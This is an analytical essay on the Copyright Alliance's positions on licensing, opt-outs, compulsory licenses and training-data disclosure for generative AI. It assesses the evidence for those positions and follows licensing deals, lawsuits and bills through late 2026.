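- Elsevier, Wiley and other journal publishers offered licenses for text and data mining.
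- Canva, a design software company, had promised $200 million over three years in creator and AI royalties.
- Adobe had trained Firefly on its own stock library, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they appear. The Elsevier terms that the Alliance quotes cover noncommercial research by subscribers, which is very different from training a commercial chatbot. Canva's $200 million includes royalties that may be unrelated to training. The Alliance also lists a partnership between IBM and Adobe, but it was meant to help customers use Firefly, and the Alliance does not say that the partnership included licensing any works for training. The remaining examples are a handful of training deals, mostly for pictures.

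The Alliance concedes that the "overwhelming majority" of works used for training were unlicensed, and that the deals so far seemed limited to large companies with large collections. Individual creators had largely missed out. This complicates its argument about lost fees, because the creators who most need the money would have the most trouble showing that a licensing market exists for their work. The Alliance replies that licenses would probably have been available sooner if developers had asked for them.

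The contributors who were paid received little. In a footnote, the Alliance cites a survey by a photographer named Kneschke, which found an average payment of $0.0078 per image and a median of $0.0069. Someone with 2,000 images would have earned about $15. The footnote presents these figures alongside Adobe's bonus for Firefly contributors, but they probably describe Shutterstock's payments, because the survey concerned a "Contributors Fund", the name of Shutterstock's program.

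Adobe's Firefly is the Alliance's favorite example of responsible training, but the Alliance's description of the training data was incomplete. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, a rival image generator. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, so Adobe could still say it had trained on its stock library. The Alliance itself says Midjourney's base model was trained on artists' works, so some of the material the Alliance objects to may have reached Firefly indirectly.

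A work can also be licensed without its creator clearly consenting to AI training. Adobe maintained that it already had the legal right to train on works people had uploaded to its platform, but contributors who had joined to sell stock photographs may never have made a separate decision about AI.

### Whether licensing can work at scale

Developers and their supporters say that licensing is impractical whatever the price. Sy Damle, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that successful training requires "many billions of pieces of content". He said a licensing scheme of that size would be many orders of magnitude larger than anything in the history of American law. The law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey had argued that a developer has no plausible way to license all the works when they belong to thousands of different owners.

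The Alliance replies that large-scale copying cannot be lawful just because it is large, since that would give infringers a reason to copy more. This is a good answer to anyone who treats inconvenience as a complete defense, but it is weaker under the fourth fair use factor, where the Office's approach makes the difficulty of licensing directly relevant.

The Alliance's first example of workable licensing is music streaming services, which license vast catalogs. But in the United States those services rely partly on a compulsory license for musical compositions, and the Alliance opposes a compulsory license for AI. Record companies license their recordings voluntarily, but a few large companies control most of the popular ones, whereas no small group of companies controls the text on the web.

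The Alliance also lists collective organizations that could help with licensing. The Copyright Clearance Center is a strong example, since it already collects and distributes royalties for literary works. The Artists Rights Society and a similar body for illustrators and photographers are less relevant because, as the Alliance describes them, they collect payments required by foreign laws, which is different from negotiating voluntary licenses with developers. New collectives may also want the Justice Department's view on whether joint negotiation would break antitrust law. The Alliance says this review can take up to two years and suggests giving the department more resources.

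The Alliance's reply describes a standard that could reduce some of the cost. It embeds licensing terms in an image file, so that a developer's software can read them and find the owner's offer. The standard would not help with copies that have lost this information.

The Alliance also argues that developers need less material than they say. It cites MusicGen, a music generator that Meta trained on licensed recordings. Google had trained a rival system on far more music, but reviewers and Meta's own researchers found that MusicGen produced better results. The Alliance concludes that language models could likewise use "considerably less" text if the text were of high quality.

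MusicGen is useful evidence about music, but it does not show how much text a language model needs. The two music systems also differed in design, so the quality of the recordings may not explain the result. The Alliance cites no language model trained on licensed text alone.

Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) have since provided some better evidence in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained two language models on it. The models performed about as well as early Llama models of similar size that Meta had trained with a similar amount of computing power. So a developer can build a capable language model without scraping everything, as the Alliance said. But these models were small by 2025 standards, and their developers used free text instead of buying licenses from authors.

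Meta's experience shows that licenses can be hard to buy. According to the opinion in *Kadrey*, the company discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for books, then found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights because individual authors had kept them. Chhabria still wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

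### The objection that payments would be tiny

Several commenters, including Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that licensing would bring most creators very little money. The Alliance replies that whether a developer needs a license is a separate question from how the money is shared out, and that small royalties can add up when there are enough uses.

The first reply is right, because a low price does not make a work free to take, and an author may want to refuse a license for reasons other than money. The second is more doubtful for individuals. The Alliance cites a forecast that AI will add more than $4 trillion to the global economy, but most of that would go to businesses that use AI, and the forecast does not estimate what a particular photographer would receive.

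Books have turned out to be much more expensive to license than stock photographs. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training license, half of the $5,000 that an AI company was paying. Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft. At $5,000 each, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others used, would cost a developer almost $1 billion.

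A few large companies could afford the licenses, but a university laboratory could not. The Alliance dismisses the fear that licensing would entrench monopolies, saying that payments would go to individual and corporate copyright owners alike. This doesn't address the fear, which is about which developers can afford to pay.

### The licensing market since 2023

The licensing market has grown since the Alliance filed its comments. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Universal Music and Warner Music settled lawsuits against AI music generators in late 2025 and agreed to license music to them, which supports the Alliance's view that licensing can work in music.

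More developers signed deals in 2026, though usually without publishing a price. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In November, Meta reached a multi-year deal with the magazine publisher Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The same month, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, after long relying on fair use while its rivals paid. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) linked the change to election night, so Anthropic may have been buying current news more than training text.

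That distinction matters for factor four. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, says that training is becoming less common in them. Publishers increasingly sell other things, such as the right to retrieve an article and use it in an answer. Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026) reports that Yahoo became the first customer of a collective license in November 2026. The license sets payments by how much an AI product uses a publisher's content and whether it credits the source. This is evidence that collective licensing can work, but much weaker evidence that developers will pay for the right to train.

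The trend is mixed. Google was reportedly seeking broader agreements with publishers that would let it train its models on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the newspaper has joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licenses. Common terms could make it cheaper for developers to deal with many publishers at once.

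Smaller publishers may get little from licensing. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, called the News Corp deal an exception and said anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". The Alliance had hoped in 2023 that developers would soon start licensing from individual creators as well. The best-documented deals since then are mostly with large companies, and HarperCollins's offer reached authors only because a large publisher negotiated for them.

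## What the Alliance asked lawmakers to refuse and to require

When the Copyright Office asked whether generative AI called for new legislation, the Copyright Alliance answered that the Copyright Act did not "at this time" need an AI amendment covering all copyright owners. CCIA (2023), the technology trade group, also told the Office that the existing Act was sufficient. Each side expected to win under existing law, because the Alliance thinks the Act requires developers to get licenses, while CCIA thinks fair use covers training.

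The Alliance attached several qualifications to its answer:

- The answer concerns only the Copyright Act. The Alliance calls legislation on transparency "necessary", but expects it to sit outside the Act because it would cover more than copyright.
- The Alliance still supports general copyright reforms that would affect AI companies. One concerns section 1202, which prohibits stripping out information that identifies a work and its owner. Owners must now show that whoever removed the information knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement. The Alliance would require proof only that the removal was knowing or reckless.
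- It would consider a narrow law for one industry if that industry broadly agrees and the law leaves everyone else's works alone. The law must not create a new exception for training, a compulsory license, an opt-out approach or copyright in purely AI-generated output.
- "At this time" refers to the pending lawsuits. If the courts misapply copyright law, the Alliance says, Congress may need to correct them.

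With the last qualification, the Alliance leaves the question to the courts only as long as they decide it the way the Alliance wants. Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training was fair use is presumably the kind of decision the Alliance had in mind, though one trial judge's ruling does not settle the law.

### Compulsory licenses

American songwriters are already subject to a compulsory license. Once a song's owner has authorized a recording of it, other musicians may record their own versions without the owner's permission. A panel of federal judges sets the royalty if the parties don't agree on one. A similar license for AI would let a developer train on any published novel by paying the official rate, even if its author objected.

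The Copyright Alliance does not want Congress to create any new compulsory licenses, for AI or anything else. It objects that copyright owners would lose the right to refuse a use and that the government would set prices instead of the market. It predicts that owners who cannot recover what they invest will produce fewer and worse works.

It also quotes the Copyright Office's past statements. In 2000 Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights, told Congress that compulsory licenses replace the market's judgment with "government-set price controls". In 2005 she said Congress should enact them only in exceptional cases, "when the marketplace is incapable of working". In 2019 the Office again recommended phasing out the compulsory license for satellite television.

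These statements make it awkward for the Office to favor a compulsory license, but Peters's test does not rule one out. A developer could accept the test and argue that no market can handle billions of works with unknown owners. The Alliance would then have to show that voluntary licensing works at that scale, and its evidence for that is mixed.

The argument about investment depends on what a compulsory license would replace. An illustrator who could otherwise demand a fee and refuse bad offers would be worse off under one. But if courts find that training is fair use, she gets nothing, and even a low official rate would be an improvement. The Alliance considers only the first case because it assumes that developers need permission.

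### Opt-outs

An opt-out rule would treat a copyright owner's silence as permission, which the Copyright Act does not. The Copyright Alliance points out that Congress would have to pass a law to create such a rule, and says it would "vehemently oppose" that law, with one possible exception.

In its December reply, the Copyright Alliance relies on *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater, a news monitoring company, had scraped AP stories from the websites of newspapers that licensed them. It argued that AP had implicitly permitted this by not requiring the newspapers to use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages web crawlers may visit. The court refused to shift the burden of preventing unauthorized use onto the copyright owner. But the decision interprets existing law, which an opt-out statute would change.

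The practical objections are stronger. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and because the file covers web addresses rather than works, it doesn't protect copies posted elsewhere. A photographer who licenses a picture for an ad cannot make every site that runs the ad block crawlers, and pirate sites are even less likely to block them. The Alliance also doubts that independent creators have the time or expertise to police their works, and asks how they could opt out without knowing who is using those works.

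A site can use robots.txt to block one crawler and admit another, as the *Meltwater* court noted. The Alliance therefore overstates one of its complaints, that the file would also keep out search engines, which most owners want to let in. Its own footnotes cite reports that The New York Times and CNN had blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Selective blocking works only if companies use separate crawlers for search and training and identify them honestly.

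A "do not train" tag inside an image file avoids some of these problems because it stays with the picture. The Alliance mentions a standard for such tags from the IPTC, a technical body for the news industry. But the tags don't address past copying, and developers may remove them while preparing a dataset.

The Alliance's last objection is that a developer cannot reliably remove a work from a model that has already trained on it. In 2023 it knew of one research group that had tried this with a single work, the Harry Potter books, and the researchers were unsure the method would scale. The Alliance argues that opting out comes too late if removal is impossible, and that a license would have been cheaper if removal is possible but expensive.

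A footnote in the December reply weakens this argument. It quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI employee, who said that nobody would be using today's models in a year and that developers would train new ones from scratch. If he is right, a late opt-out could still keep a book out of the next model, though the current one, already trained on the book, would stay in use until then.

The Alliance opposes an opt-out rule, which would treat an owner's silence as consent, but it wants developers to respect any opt-outs that owners use. It would treat training on a work whose owner has opted out as willful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work instead of the usual maximum of $30,000.

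### Exceptions in other countries

The European Union already has an opt-out rule for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. It allows commercial mining unless the owner objects in a form that software can read. Scientific researchers may mine works despite an objection. Commercial users and researchers both need lawful access to the works. Britain's exception covers only noncommercial research, while Japan and Singapore allow commercial mining on broader terms.

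The Copyright Alliance urges the United States not to adopt any of these four exceptions. It says they may violate the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty's three-step test allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The Alliance argues that the Japanese and Singaporean exceptions clearly fail this test and that the growing market for training licenses makes all four harder to defend.

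CCIA replied that the licensing argument is circular, because selling training licenses is part of a work's normal exploitation only if training needs a license. It also thought the Alliance had played down foreign support for exceptions. The Alliance had counted the EU, with its 27 member countries, as one of only four jurisdictions with AI exceptions, and had not mentioned an Israeli government opinion that training is generally fair use. CCIA is right that the count of four understates foreign support, but that doesn't mean the United States should copy any particular exception.

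### The exception for extended collective licenses

The Copyright Alliance might tolerate an opt-out only as part of an extended collective license. Congress would authorize an organization to license, say, all books for AI training, on terms that bind even authors who never joined it. Unlike under a compulsory license, authors could withdraw their books and the government would not set the price.

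The Alliance offers this as a fallback in case developers do not start licensing from individual creators. It would not oppose such a law if organizations and individual creators in an industry generally agree to it, and if it affects only that industry and type of work. The scheme would also have to notify all creators and make opting out very simple.

The Alliance's promise not to oppose an extended collective license that lets authors opt out seems to conflict with its answer on legislation. There it said it would consider an industry law only if the law did not create "an opt-out approach for training or use". The Alliance probably meant the license as an exception to this general condition but did not say so. It is "amenable to considering" laws that meet the condition, but promises only not to oppose an extended collective license.

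It is unclear how anyone would establish a "general consensus" among book authors, who range from best-selling novelists to academics who want as many readers as possible. An author who learned about the license a year late could also withdraw her novel from future training, but it would be hard to remove from a model already trained on it.

The Copyright Office's May 2025 report came close to the Alliance's position. The Office preferred to leave licensing to the market, but said Congress should consider a targeted remedy, such as an extended collective license, if the market failed for particular types of works. It also regarded a general opt-out rule as inconsistent with the principle that using a work requires its owner's consent.

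### The record for one book

The Alliance is much more willing to have Congress regulate disclosure. It wants the law to require developers to keep and publish training records if they train on other people's works without a license and make the model available to the public, directly or indirectly. Companies that build products on someone else's model would have the same duty and also have to name the model.

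Suppose a nonprofit scrapes a novel from a pirate site and includes it in a dataset of books. A company downloads the dataset, trains a chatbot on it and withdraws the chatbot on June 30, 2027. The table below lists the eight items the Copyright Alliance wants developers to record, with invented entries for the novel.

| Item | Entry for the novel |
|---|---|
| Which work the developer ingested | Title, author and ISBN |
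| How it used the work | Initial training of the chatbot's language model |
| When it ingested the work | March 2024 |
| Legal basis for collecting it | Fair use; no license |
| How it acquired the work | Download of the nonprofit's dataset, which took the novel from a pirate site |
| Changes to a third party's dataset | Removal of duplicate books |
| Whether it gave copies to third parties | Yes, to a contractor that cleans text |
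| Whether it kept copies | Yes |

Because the company kept a copy, it would also have to record how long it keeps the copy and how it protects the copy from hackers. It would have to preserve the whole record for at least seven years after the chatbot was last available to the public, so until at least June 30, 2034. That is more than twice the three years a copyright owner normally has to sue, though the three years may not start until the owner discovers the infringement.

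The public could search these records, but a developer would not have to disclose works it owns, and a license could include reasonable confidentiality terms. An author could therefore find out that a company had copied her novel from a pirate site, but perhaps not what the company paid another author for a license.

For works that developers have already used without a license, the Alliance makes three further demands:

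1. A public database of the works, which owners can search using standard details such as the artist and track name of a recording.
2. A public database of the web addresses that the developer scraped.
3. A model that, when someone asks, discloses whether it was trained on a particular work.

The third demand is the least realistic. A language model can't reliably identify what was in its training set and may confidently give a wrong answer. The developer could connect the chatbot to the first database, but copyright owners could search that database themselves.

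The second demand conflicts with the Alliance's own warning that disclosures should not help spread unlicensed copies. With a list of scraped addresses, an author could see where a developer found her novel, but anyone else could use the same list to download it for free. The developer could reveal pirate addresses only to copyright owners, but then the database would no longer be fully public.

### Cost, trade secrets and identifying works

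The Copyright Alliance says keeping records "should not be onerous or expensive", because developers already organize and clean their datasets before training. It says developers need only track which datasets they use and, if they build their own, where the material came from. In a footnote, it cites two companies that sell software for managing training data.

That would take little effort, but the Alliance asks for more. A developer that knows it used a certain collection of web pages does not know every photograph, poem and article in it, let alone who owns them. The two companies, as the Alliance quotes them, offer to monitor data and improve models, which is different from tracing copyright owners.

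Books and commercial recordings are easy to list because they usually have standard identifying numbers. Most photographs and blog posts have none, and copyright protects them without registration. Developers say they need enormous quantities of such material. CCIA told the Office that a realistic language model needs "a very large number of examples, reflecting a broad range of speech". Large developers could probably afford to list books and songs, but listing every copyrighted work on the web may be impossible.

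The Alliance says a list of web addresses is not an adequate record, since owners may not know where copies of their works have ended up. It also complains that developers strip out metadata that identifies works. A rule against this would make records more useful with little extra work, but it could not restore information that a file had already lost.

Developers also treat the makeup of their training data as a trade secret. The Alliance notes that Meta refused to disclose how it had trained Llama 2. In December 2025, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block a California disclosure law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

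The trade secret concern has some merit, because a competitor could learn a lot from a full account of which sources a developer chose and how it used them. The Alliance's scheme has no trade secret exception, and its confidentiality exception covers only licensed works. But an author wants to know whether the developer copied her novel, and disclosing that would tell a competitor very little. A law could let owners search for their own works without requiring the developer to publish the whole collection.

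### Disclosure laws since 2023

The Alliance predicted in October 2023 that the United States would probably require developers to retain or disclose training records "before too long". Congress has not passed such a requirement. The EU and California have passed disclosure laws, but neither requires anything like a record for each book.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including licensed and user data. For scraped material, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce it from August 2026,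 and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires generative AI developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including their sources or owners, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

The novelist in the example would not learn what she wants to know under either law. The EU summary might name the nonprofit's dataset. The California summary would show that the company had used copyrighted material, which she had probably guessed. These laws are far cheaper to comply with than the Alliance's scheme because they require information about collections of works rather than individual works. They mainly help owners who can find out some other way what a named dataset contains.

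The TRAIN Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would do more for a copyright owner. If she believed in good faith that a developer had used her work, she could subpoena the training records that would identify the work. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. Only the owner would receive the records, which largely answers the trade secret objection. But she would first need to suspect a particular developer, which the Alliance's database would not require.

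Senator Peter Welch introduced the first version of the TRAIN Act in November 2024. The Copyright Alliance, in its *November 2024 Roundup of Copyright News* (2024), welcomed an "important" AI transparency bill introduced that month, almost certainly this one. Welch and three other senators reintroduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild among the act's supporters.

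Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced another bill, the CLEAR Act, on February 10, 2026, according to C4IP's *Council for Innovation Promotion Applauds Introduction of the Copyright Labeling and Ethical...* (2026). It would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data. The requirement is closer to the public record the Alliance wanted, but it would bring back the difficulty of identifying works on the web. The Office's 2025 recommendations were about licensing and did not include a disclosure law.

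### Congress waits for the courts

Both bills were still proposals in late November 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. The same is true of several broader bills that, Giella reports, would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Those bills go beyond the narrow industry laws that the Alliance said in 2023 it would consider, although it might support one as a correction if the courts rule against copyright owners.

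The White House opposes that kind of correction. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defense. The administration does favor letting copyright owners bargain collectively with developers without risking antitrust liability, which would remove an obstacle to voluntary licensing that the Alliance identified.

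The Alliance is still arguing its case in court and promoting voluntary licenses. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the OpenAI litigation on October 29. Its chief executive, Kupferschmid (2026), counted more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, most involving fair use, in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. On the other side, McSherry and Noble (2026) argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that copyright law should not change for generative AI, in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.
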